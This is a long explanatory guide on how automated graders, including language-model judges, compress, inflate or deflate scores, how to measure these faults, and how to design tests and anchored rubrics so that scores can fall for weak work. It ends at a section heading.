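# How to make automated graders able to lower scores as well as raise them

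## How an automated grader produces a score, and what it means for the score to be able to fall

An automated grader is a program that reads a piece of work and gives it a score. Testing companies have used such programs on student essays for decades, and the older ones learned to imitate scores that people had already given. Most newer ones are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can grade without any scored examples if someone describes the criteria in ordinary words and asks for a number. Language models now grade essays, exam answers, research papers and much of what other language models write. Researchers also call such a model a judge, an autograder or an autorater.

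Many of these graders rarely give a low score to work that deserves one. Some rate nearly everything highly. Others score all work near the middle of the scale, so a very bad essay scores only a fraction of a point below an ordinary one.

### One essay's way through a grader

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, ran a fairly typical grader on 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, each with a human score from 1 to 6. They tested 18 openly downloadable language models on all the essays. Each model received the essay, the rubric (the written criteria, here one description for each of the six scores) and an instruction to act as an expert essay rater. Graders often also receive the task that the work responds to. For example, the translation graders that Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* received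 the source sentence along with the translation.

An automated grader outputs a score and a rationale. Rangel and Davalos asked models for a whole number from 1 to 6 followed by a one-sentence explanation, in a fixed format. An explanation written after the score cannot change it, though some of the models wrote out long reasoning before giving either.

A program may then adjust the number. In one run of the same study, the program combined the average score from three models with the logarithm of the essay's length, using weights fitted on 100 human-scored essays. A 610-word essay to which all three models had given a 3 came out at 3.68, which falls in the band for a 4. The human score was 5. Under the same formula, a 200-word essay with three 3s comes out at about 2.2 and receives a 2. Rangel and Davalos advise against counting length where the score has consequences for the writer. A last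 step may round the result and clip it to the allowed range, as in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), so that a computed 6.4 on a six-point scale becomes a 6.

The student's final score may be lower or higher than the one the model wrote. A remedy for overrating can change what the model reads, the rubric's instructions for handling faults the model finds, or the arithmetic applied to its score afterwards.

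### Five essays and three faulty graders

To call a score too high, one needs something to compare it with. The usual yardstick is the human reference score, the mark that one or more human markers gave the same work. Write q for that score and s for the grader's. A straight line with some scatter describes many graders tolerably well:

s = a + b·q + e

Here b is the slope, the number of points the grader's score rises when the human score rises by one. The constant a shifts every score by the same amount, and e is noise, which varies randomly from essay to essay and averages zero. A perfect grader has a = 0, b = 1 and no noise.

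The signed error is the grader's score minus the human reference score, so a positive error means the grader was too generous. In the model, it equals a + (b − 1)·q + e. If b is 1, the error is a on every essay, apart from noise, and this constant error is called an offset. A grader's general tendency to score low is called severity, and a general tendency to score high is called leniency. If b is between 0 and 1, the grader squeezes the scores together, which is called compression. If a is also positive, the error is positive for the weakest work, falls to zero at q = a/(1 − b), and is negative for work above that point.

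Suppose three graders without noise score five essays that deserve 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. The first adds one point to every deserved score. The second follows s = 3.5 + 0.3·q, a line with a slope of 0.3, where q is the deserved score and s is the score it gives. The third agrees with the human marker from 7 upwards and gives a 7 to anything worse, so no straight line can describe its scores.

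| Human score | Adds a point | Slope 0.3 | Never below 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.6 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.2 | 9 |

All three graders overrate the worst essay, but each needs a different fix. Subtracting one point fully corrects the add-a-point grader. No constant can correct the slope-0.3 grader. Subtracting 2.8, for example, gives the worst essay the 1 it deserves but lowers the best essay to 3.4. Its scores have to be rescaled with (s − 3.5)/0.3, which in a real grader would also multiply the noise by more than three. The never-below-7 grader has to change how it grades, because it gives four essays of very different quality the same score and no arithmetic on that score can separate them.

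Slopes above 1 also occur. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a language model and one human rater scored 20 pairs of program code, each with a raw and a cleaned-up version. They ranked the versions similarly, but the gap between versions was 2.8 times as large in the model's scores as in the human's. With one rater and 20 pairs, it is hard to know whose scores reflected the gap correctly. The slope also depends on which score is used to predict the other. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) predicts the human score from the grader's, as a correction must, and in that direction the slope-0.3 grader has a slope of about 3.3.

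Compression is easy to find in practice. Across the 18 models in Rangel and Davalos, essays that human raters had scored 6 received 4.00 on average, and essays they had scored 1 received 2.15. A line through those two averages has a slope of 0.37. Yet 12 of the 18 models scored below the human raters on average. A grader can score too low overall and still score the worst work too high, so a general instruction to mark lower would address the wrong problem.

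A ceiling effect is the extreme case at the top of the scale, where so many scores sit at or near the maximum that better and worse work look the same. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) graded summaries written by five language models on three public collections of documents, and every overall average fell between 9.0 and 9.55 out of 10. On one criterion, whether the summary invented anything, no average was below 9.97. They point out that near-identical scores do not make the summaries equally good, though the scores alone cannot rule out that all the summaries were excellent. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several graders scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The two GPT-OSS models used much of the 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 models gave scores clustered near 10, and this clustering must come from the graders because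 the solutions were the same.

When a high score means harm, as with the bias scores in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), all these directions reverse, and the concern is a grader that rarely gives high scores.

### Measures of the faults

The same three graders look quite different depending on the measure.

| Measure | Adds a point | Slope 0.3 | Never below 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
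| Mean signed error | +1.0 | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| Signed error, weak essays (1 and 3) | +1.0 | +2.1 | +5.0 |
| Signed error, middle essay (5) | +1.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Signed error, strong essays (7 and 9) | +1.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

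**Mean signed error** is the average of the signed errors. Many papers call it bias, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls it the offset, which is accurate only if the error is constant. The slope-0.3 grader has a mean signed error of exactly zero because the points it adds to low scores cancel the points it takes from high ones. This happens with real graders too. Kimi-K2.6, one of the 18 essay graders, had a mean signed error of −0.01 even though it compressed its scores like the rest.

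When there is a pass mark, a grader that is only slightly too generous on average can still pass many more answers than people would. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared language models' scores with those of workers who rated AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations, on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable without edits. GPT-OSS-120B scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, but its scores bunched near the pass mark, and it passed 78.4% of the answers while the workers passed 61.1%.

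**Signed error within each quality band** is the most direct measure of whether weak work gets too much credit. Evaluators sort the work by human score, then average the signed errors separately for the weak, middling and strong groups. But human scores contain luck, and some essays land in the bottom band because their marker was having a harsh day. A second marker would give those essays higher scores, and so would a perfectly good grader, so some of the apparent compression comes from the human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) checks for this by sorting essays with one human marker's scores and measuring errors against another's.

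**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap between the grader's score and the human score. It ignores the sign, so it doesn't show whether the grader scores too high or too low. A useless grader can also have a low error, as *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns. If every essay in a class deserves a 6 or a 7, a grader that always answers 6.5 is never off by more than half a point, even though it doesn't separate the better essays from the worse ones.

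**The ratio of standard deviations** compares the spread of the grader's scores with the spread of the human scores. A value well below 1 suggests compression, but a value near 1 doesn't rule it out, because noise also spreads scores out. In the linear model, the ratio equals the slope divided by the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is why the median model in Rangel and Davalos could have a ratio of 0.62 with a slope of only about 0.37. Similarly, a grader whose scores have the same spread as the human scores and correlate with them at 0.6 has a slope of 0.6, so it still overrates the weakest work if its average matches the human average.

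**Rank correlation** measures only how closely the grader's ordering of the work matches the human marker's. It doesn't change if a constant is added to every score or if the scores are compressed without changing their order, so it cannot detect the first two faults in the table. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several measures side by side for this reason. In an example from Lyu and Thompson, a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a grader rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 7 the worker accepts three of the summaries and the grader accepts none.

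**Quadratic weighted kappa** (QWK) is the standard measure of agreement between two sets of essay scores. It is one minus the ratio of two sums. The first adds up the squared difference between the two scores for each essay. The second is what that sum would be on average if someone shuffled the grader's scores at random among the essays. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than shuffling gives 0, and a miss by four points weighs sixteen times as much as a miss by one. A QWK of at least 0.70 is a common requirement in testing. The best of Rangel and Davalos's 18 models reached 0.604, while two human raters reach 0.745 on the same essays.

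Offsets and compression both affect QWK, but QWK does not show which one is present, as Rangel and Davalos stress. The five essays illustrate this. The slope-0.3 grader has a QWK of 0.55. On a scale long enough to allow it, a grader whose only error was adding 3.6 points to every essay would also have a QWK of 0.55, even though subtracting 3.6 from each score would make it perfect.

### Symmetric scores, balanced errors and a route downwards

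People who want a grader to "go down as well as up" may mean any of three things, and one can be true of a grader without the others.

One is a symmetric distribution, with as many scores below the middle of the scale as above it. This is only right if the quality of the work is spread that way, and often it isn't. The human scores of the 1,000 school essays average 2.94, well under the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so a grader with scores centred on 3.5 would overrate them by more than half a point on average. Lyu and Thompson's workers, in contrast, scored mostly above the midpoint. They gave 61.1% of the answers a 7 or more out of 9, but under a distribution symmetric around 5, no more than half could score that high.

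When most of the work is good, forcing scores to be symmetric makes them less accurate. If five essays deserve 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, then scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are symmetric but on average 3.8 points too low. In a realistic example from Mehrabi and colleagues, three of the graders scored human-written translations and summaries of the kind used as reference answers. They gave these texts averages of 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7. They gave the output of real AI systems averages of 3.3 to 3.7, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4. No human scores confirm the 4.3, so it may be a little generous. But the graders could evidently give lower scores to weaker work, and forcing the reference answers down to an average of 3 would have taken more than a point off texts that probably deserved their scores.

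A grader can also produce the right distribution of scores but give the low scores to the wrong essays. If it gave the five essays from the first table 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, in that order, its distribution would match the human one exactly, but the worst essay would get the top score. Morandi makes the general point by separating three checks: whether the average is correct, whether individual scores are accurate, and whether the distribution has the right shape.

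Balanced errors are a better aim. A grader's errors are balanced if its average signed error is near zero at every level of essay quality, meaning that overly generous and overly harsh scores roughly cancel out. In the linear model, this means a = 0 and b = 1. Noise can remain, so an individual student may still get too low a score, but bad essays as a group are no longer favored at the expense of good ones.

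The third thing is a way for the score to fall, meaning a step in the procedure where a finding about the work makes the score lower than it would otherwise have been. Examples are a deduction for a factual error and a written description of what a 2 looks like, which gives the model something to match a poor essay against. One can check the design for such a step before the grader has scored anything, but finding out whether scores fall for the right work requires testing. A deduction does nothing if the model misses the error, and if the model flags errors everywhere, the deduction just makes the grader harsher.

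That second outcome has happened in practice. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the worker on 86% of the answers and averaged 3.23 points lower across all of them. It passed 3.0% of the answers, while the workers passed 61.1%. Rangel and Davalos found a milder case when they used 100 human-scored essays to redraw the boundaries between scores for their best single model. The share of the worst essays that correctly received a 1 rose from 21% to 54%, but the share of all essays whose score missed the human score by two points or more also rose, from 6.6% to 19.6%.

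## Why graders fail to give low scores, and how to test for it

A grader can fail to give a low score for several reasons. Training may have left the model writing a few numbers far too often. The model may miss a fault in the work, or describe it but deduct almost nothing. The program that reads the score may discard the part of the model's output that pointed to a lower one. Many graders also have the opposite problem and score too low, so it helps to find out which problem a grader has before correcting it.

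### Bunched scores after alignment training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which is called alignment training. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether alignment training makes a model's scores bunch together. They compared four small, older models (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2) before and after alignment. Each version scored translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, and each final score was the average of ten tries.

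After alignment, many scores clustered around 8, even for language pairs whose human scores had very different distributions. Sato and colleagues measured this clustering with kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and very large when nearly all scores are the same. On English–German translations, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5, while Gemma's scores went from 0.3 before alignment to 128 after.

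That is the most extreme case. Across the translation and grammar tests, kurtosis rose after alignment in 27 of 40 comparisons. It rose in all 12 grammar comparisons, but in translation it rose on only two of seven language pairs for Llama and only one for Qwen. Correlation with human scores rose in 32 of the 40. The unaligned models had spread their scores partly because they followed the instructions badly and answered somewhat at random. So alignment made most of these graders better at telling good work from bad, but it also made some of them overuse one number.

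Spreading the scores out didn't reliably improve their correlation with human scores. More random sampling reduced the bunching but didn't generally improve the correlation. Reweighting Llama's English grammar scores towards the human distribution cut their kurtosis from 3.5 to 1.0, but their correlation with human scores fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Shortening the scale to 1–5 raised the grammar correlation for three of the four models and lowered it slightly for Qwen.

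Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* that alignment has this effect because the people whose preferences guide the training avoid extreme ratings, and the models learn to do the same. They had no unaligned models to compare, so this remains a hypothesis, but they tested two rival explanations. Their graders scored clock drawings, a screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings that deserved one and a 5 to only 22% of those that deserved a 5. It was able to give a 5, since it gave one to 26 of the 100 drawings that deserved a 4.

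GPT-5 may not have known what a 0 or a 5 looks like, or medical words may have made it cautious, but neither fully explains the problem, particularly at the low end. Showing it 30 scored drawings raised the share of correct 5s to 52%, but the share of correct 0s only to 41%. Removing medical words from the prompt made its errors larger and lowered the share of correct 5s to 5%.

### Missed faults, and faults that cost almost nothing

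A grader needs a reason to give a low score, and its review may not contain one. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) studied 98 health research outputs that specialists had scored from 1 to 4 for an internal assessment at a British university. A language model reviewed each output first without the human score, then with it in the prompt as a hint. A second model checked how many of the specialists' points each review covered, counting a partly covered point as half.

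When the model had scored too low and the hint corrected it, the reviews covered 76% of the strengths the specialists had named. When it had scored too high and the hint corrected it, they covered only 24% of the weaknesses. Coverage was about 10% for weaknesses in method or practical impact.

A hint can lower a model's score as well as raise it. It corrected 31 of 68 underestimates and 38 of 82 overestimates, which is 46% in both cases. The two directions differed much more in the reasons given than in the correction rate. Many reviews lowered the score without giving the specialists' reasons for doing so. Coverage of weaknesses was only slightly lower when the score stayed too high (0.20), so finding those weaknesses can't be the main reason scores fell. The praise differed more clearly. Reviews with corrected scores used less language about novelty and world-leading work, while reviews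 whose scores stayed too high used slightly more.

The model did criticise the research, but often for different reasons than the specialists. About 26% of its score-lowering points concerned the amount of evidence, such as a small sample, compared with 15% of the specialists' points. Only 4% concerned limited practical impact, compared with 15% for the specialists. A reviewer can complain about sample size in almost any paper, whereas judging impact probably takes more knowledge of the field. These results come mainly from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and most of the outputs deserved a 3, so the results are weak evidence of how it would review very bad research.

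*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a similar gap between GPT-4o's marks and an examining committee's for AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. The committee found numerous legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o largely overlooked. GPT-4o gave 90 points to the best answer and 85 to a much worse one.

In research-level mathematics, graders often give fluent but wrong solutions high scores. Each problem in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* came with four correct and five wrong solutions written by language models, and the two Qwen3 graders scored 53% of the wrong ones above their own average for the problem. Of 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B scored above average and the paper's own method scored below average, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to check the argument, and 77 contained invalid reasoning. The gap between the grader's scores for correct and wrong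 solutions also shrank as the problems got harder for the grader itself to solve.

But sometimes the model finds the fault and still gives a high score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases where a grader named the student's key error and still gave too many points. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) changed five numbers in the text of research papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. The AI reviewers quoted the wrong numbers in more than 90% of reviews, yet lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100. Asking such a reviewer to look harder would do little, because it has already found the error.

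### The most likely score and the average score

Before a model writes its score, it computes a probability for each number it could write. Most programs keep only the number the model writes, which is usually the most probable one (the mode). Suppose a model grading an essay from 1 to 5 puts a probability of 0.6 on a 4 and 0.4 on a 2. The mode is 4, but the mean, which weights each score by its probability, is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2.

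For a second essay, the model might assign a probability of 0.95 to a score of 4 and 0.05 to a score of 2. The mode is also 4, but the mean is 3.9. Reading only the mode makes the two essays look equally good and hides the model's high uncertainty about the first.

The mean can also raise a score. If a grader puts 0.6 probability on a 1 and 0.4 on a 3, the mode is 1 and the mean is 1.8. The mean equals the lowest possible score only if all the probability is on that score. Using the mean separates essays that would otherwise tie, but it doesn't correct general leniency.

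Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean and the mode of a grader's score distribution on pairs of answers where people had preferred one. A grader earned a point for ranking the preferred answer higher and half a point for a tie. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately, without first writing an explanation, switching from mode to mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. The same switch raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

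Ties explain much of the gain. With the mode, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama did so in 35%. In those pairs, the mean was higher for the answer people preferred about 70% of the time. The gain is smaller if the model writes an explanation before scoring, because most of the probability is then on one score. For GPT-4o, explaining first cut the standard deviation of the score distribution from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Wang and colleagues found that leaving the explanation out often improved accuracy.

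*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) ran a related test of whether separate scores agree with direct comparisons of the same two answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, using a finer scale and taking the mean reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Both studies are about which answer is better, so neither shows that mean scores match the scores a human marker would give.

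Score probabilities can also be hard to extract. Gemini 2.5 Flash returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and a possible score may not be among them. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) gave any missing score a probability of 0.00001. The program must also identify which digit is the score, since an explanation may contain other digits, as in "Step 2".

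The probabilities are often overconfident. In one group of direct comparisons in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the model gave the first answer an average 3% chance of being better, but it was better 31% of the time. So a probability of 0.4 on a low score is a sign of doubt and doesn't mean the low score has a 40% chance of being right. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, one can ask for the score several times and average the results, as Sato and colleagues did.

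### Many current graders are too harsh

In several recent audits, most language models gave lower scores on average than the human markers, contrary to the common assumption that they grade generously. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 set-ups on AI-written answers to work tasks, and 29 of them gave lower scores than the workers did. The median set-up scored 1.18 points below the workers on the nine-point scale. Only one worker rated each answer, so the workers may have been too generous, but a grader meant to predict what workers accept is too harsh either way.

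Essay graders show much the same pattern. Most of the graders Sunkavalli audited were harsh overall, though they overrated the weakest essays and underrated the strongest. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), every model compressed the range of marks and scored somewhat low on average. When one grader in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* disagreed with the human score for an essay trait such as grammar or vocabulary, it scored lower than the human 91% of the time. Telling such graders to be stricter would probably make them worse.

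Severity also varies a lot between models grading the same work. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) compared models with human examiners on English essays from a British school exam. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were about as severe as the examiners, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest. The test had only eight English questions, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

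In these studies, graders are often generous when they grade mathematics. The two Qwen3 models' scores had a ceiling near 10. The two models in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nearly perfect scores to most mathematics answers, and their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. But the ceiling depends on the model as well as the subject, since the GPT-OSS models didn't show it on the same problems that Qwen3 graded.

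A grader's skill at ordering answers also doesn't show whether its scores are too high or too low overall. In Lyu and Thompson's data, Claude Opus 4.7 and a specially trained version of another model were equally good at ordering two answers to the same task, but their average scores differed by 4.4 points. When the researchers repeatedly chose the set-up that ordered answers best on half the tasks, its estimate of the share of acceptable answers in the other half was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the set-up by how accurately it estimated that share reduced the error to 5.8 points.

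### Signed error by band, allowing for the marker's luck

The basic test is the signed error within each quality band, described earlier. Bad work may be rare, so it helps to collect extra examples. Zhang and colleagues collected about 100 clocks for every score level for this reason. If a band contains 20 essays and their errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the band's average error has a standard error of about 0.34 points.

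Luck in the human scores can make even a perfect grader look compressed in this test, because of regression to the mean. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes the same effect between two exams, where students with a lucky high score on the first tend to score lower on the second.

The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real differences in quality. Write r for the reliability, m for the average score and h for the score one marker gave. If luck and quality both follow bell curves, the average true quality of essays with score h is

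m + r·(h − m)

Suppose m = 6 and r = 0.7. Essays that the marker scored 2 have an average true quality of 6 + 0.7 × (2 − 6) = 3.2. A perfect grader gives them 3.2 on average, so it appears 1.2 points too generous. Essays that the marker scored 9 have an average true quality of 8.1, so the same grader appears 0.9 points too harsh.

As mentioned earlier, the remedy is to sort the essays by one marker's scores and measure errors against another's. The second marker doesn't share the first one's random errors, so the second marker's average in the lowest band is also 3.2, and the perfect grader's apparent error disappears. The table compares the perfect grader with one whose scores really are compressed, with a slope of 0.5 around the average of 6.

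| First marker's score | Second marker's average | Perfect grader: error against first marker | Perfect grader: error against second marker | Compressed grader: error against first marker | Compressed grader: error against second marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 8.1 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −1.95 | −1.05 |

If not every essay has a second marker, you can roughly correct the observed slope by dividing it by the reliability. The school-essay graders that Rangel and Davalos tested had a slope of about 0.37, and the agreement between two human raters on those essays was 0.745. Using 0.745 as the reliability gives a corrected slope of about 0.5. So luck may explain some of the apparent compression, but a good deal of it is real.

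Markers can give the same work very different scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer that three Thai bar examiners scored 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The candidate had reached the right conclusions without naming one section of the law, and the first examiner treated that omission as decisive. This answer would be sorted into the bottom band or near the top, depending on the examiner. *Beyond correlation* (2024) shows that unreliable scores can also make a grader look as good as a person. When two markers disagree on a label, even a random third label agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. The test is therefore worth repeating on work where the markers agree.

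Errors at the ends of the scale can only go towards the middle. A drawing that deserves a 0, for example, can only be scored too high. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by comparing GPT-5 with an image model trained on human-scored clocks. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's. The difference is better evidence of compression than the 34.0% alone.

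### Planting faults of increasing seriousness

A second test needs no human scores to begin with. The tester takes a piece of work, makes a copy with a known fault, and has the grader score both. Any luck in a human score drops out, because the test compares the work only with itself. A useful set contains

- the original;
- a copy with harmless changes, such as different wording with the same meaning;
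- a copy with one small fault;
- a copy with several faults or one serious one;
- a copy without the main evidence or argument.

Harmless changes should leave the score about the same, and more serious faults should lower it further. Nguyen and Bagci built most of such a set from 60 recent research papers. They put one wrong number in the text of one copy of each paper, put five in another, deleted the same five numbers from a third, and removed the experiments section and every table from the last. Three Claude models of different sizes reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 100.

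Before running the test, Nguyen and Bagci decided to count a reviewer's results only if it scored the last copy, with all the evidence removed, at least 10 points lower than the original. None of the three models did, so under the researchers' rule the planned comparison of wrong and deleted numbers was inconclusive. The 3-point drop for wrong numbers also doesn't show that the reviewers judged the errors to be minor, because even removing all the evidence lowered scores by less than 10 points.

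A planted fault should affect one quality and leave the rest alone. For essays, *Inside the Scorer* (2026) gave a language model the official description of a low score for one criterion, such as grammar, and told it to keep everything else constant. "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give". The model didn't always limit its changes to one criterion. A copy meant to have only spelling and punctuation faults also lost some capital letters, which a grader might treat as a grammar problem. Someone should read the altered copies before using them.

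It also makes sense to plant several kinds of fault, because a grader may lower its scores for some and not others. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026), seven models lowered their quality scores more for faults in a program's documentation than for faults in its code, and distinguished serious from subtle faults better in the documentation. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that automatic reviewers failed to detect faults planted in the reasoning of nearly 150 papers.

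The harmless copies show whether a grader reacts to changes that shouldn't matter. If a harmless rewrite lowers the score as much as a real fault does, the drop for the fault is weak evidence that the grader recognized it. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) used a related check, changing how sophisticated the writing was in answers where writing skill wasn't supposed to count.

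Testers should record whether the grader mentions the fault as well as how far the score falls. If the grader doesn't mention the fault, it needs help finding faults. If it mentions the fault but the score barely moves, the rule that turns findings into points needs to change. The test can show whether worse copies get lower scores, but unless the rubric fixes a penalty, human markers have to score some of the altered copies to establish how large each drop should be.

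### Scoring the same work again

A grader may score the same work differently on repeated tries, which makes small drops hard to see. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models grade student-style projects with a 26-item rubric. When a model scored the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the change from one round of revision to the next was within this noise.

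Suppose repeated scores for one paper have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a planted fault lowers the score by 3 points on average. The difference between one score for the original and one for the faulty copy then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so the faulty copy will score higher than the original in about a quarter of pairs. But averaged over 60 papers, the drop has a standard error of only about 0.55 points, which makes a 3-point effect easy to detect.

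The tester should therefore score some of the work several times before planting anything, using the same model, prompt and settings as in real use. This shows how much the scores vary by chance, and so how many papers or repeats the other tests need. Repeats don't show whether the scores are right, though. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly the same score to everything and passed 97.9% of the answers. A grader like that would look consistent on a repeat test.

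## Describing every score level and showing the grader scored examples

Many rubrics describe excellent work at length but give each lower score a single word, such as "fair" or "poor". A grader using such a rubric has to guess how far below "excellent" a poor essay falls. If every score has a level description, a written statement of what work at that score looks like, the grader can give the essay a 2 because it resembles the description of a 2.

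### Behaviourally anchored rating scales

Employers had this problem with human raters long before anyone graded with software. Two supervisors may both call a nurse "good" and mean different things. In 1963 the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall published a way to build rating scales without such words. Psychologists now call these behaviourally anchored rating scales, because concrete examples of behaviour mark the points from low to high.

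Smith and Kendall built their rating scale with head nurses, who had to rate the nurses working under them. The head nurses named the qualities that mattered in the job and wrote examples of what a nurse might do at a high, acceptable or low level of each. A separate group then saw the examples without their headings and matched them to the qualities. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back into the original language, and they dropped examples that people sorted inconsistently. Judges then rated how good or bad each remaining example was. An example stayed in only if the judges roughly agreed, and their average rating became its position on the scale.

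Suppose four judges rate "leaves a change of medicine out of the handover notes" at 2, 2, 3 and 2 out of 7. The average is 2.25, and the example can mark a low point on the scale. If they rate "is friendly with patients" at 2, 6, 4 and 7, the average of 4.75 is useless because the judges disagree about what level the phrase describes.

The writer of a rubric for a language model can test it by removing the numbers from the level descriptions, shuffling the descriptions and asking a few markers to put them back in order. If people confuse the description of a 3 with the description of a 4, the grader probably will too.

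### Rewriting a vague scale

A 1–5 scale for short argumentative essays might describe each score in only a word or two: very poor, poor, fair, good, excellent. Suppose a pupil's essay clearly argues that the school should ban phones and gives two relevant reasons, that phones distract pupils and that some pupils use them for bullying. It explains neither reason and contains few errors. The essay is competent but unremarkable, and few people would object to calling it "good", so it gets a 4. That leaves only one score for all better essays.

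The writer starts rewriting at the middle score, deciding that ordinary competent work should get a 3, and describes that level using the phone essay, which takes a clear position and gives two relevant reasons but leaves them mostly unexplained. It helps to add that such an essay may be fluent and free of errors, since fluency might tempt a grader to give it a higher score.

A 4 then requires something that the ordinary essay lacks and that a grader can point to. "Well argued" is too vague. *RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable rule: an essay that lists examples without explaining how they support its position cannot score 4 or higher for its use of evidence. A 5 requires one more visible achievement. The descriptions of the low scores name specific faults, so that a 2 means more than "worse than a 3".

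| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Meets the description of a 4 and also answers a serious objection with a reason or evidence |
| 4 | Good | Takes a clear position, gives at least two relevant reasons and explains how each supports the position |
| 3 | Fair | Takes a clear position and gives at least two relevant reasons, but leaves at least one unexplained. May be fluent and free of errors |
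| 2 | Poor | Has one or more of these faults: the position is unclear or changes; only one reason is relevant; most of the essay retells the source |
| 1 | Very poor | Takes no position, gives no relevant reason, or cannot be followed |

The phone essay now gets a 3. The table gives a 2 to an essay that answers an objection brilliantly but offers only one relevant reason, and that score may be too harsh. The table's writer should decide how to score such unusual cases before grading starts.

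The wording of the levels next to the middle also affects how often people use them. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, advises that on a five-phrase scale the second and fourth phrases should be closer in meaning to the middle one than to the extremes, because this spreads the ratings out. A rater will more readily choose "slightly below the usual standard" than "poor". However, a wider spread doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate, and the advice concerns human raters.

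The wording of a rubric can affect how harshly a grader scores. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, used the official six-level rubric for a large collection of American school essays. Each of the rubric's three lowest levels applies to an essay with "ONE OR MORE" of the weaknesses listed for that level, so one serious weakness is enough to lower the score. For a 3, these weaknesses include inadequate evidence, limited organisation and an accumulation of language errors. Read literally, the rule also gives a 3 to a well-argued essay with many spelling mistakes, so it could make a grader that is already too harsh even harsher.

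In the same rubric, a 4 means "adequate mastery". Human markers gave a 3 or lower to 71% of the 2,596 essays from this collection that Pu and colleagues used for testing. A grader that treats "adequate" as "typical" will therefore overrate the typical essay by about a point.

### Editing one boundary at a time

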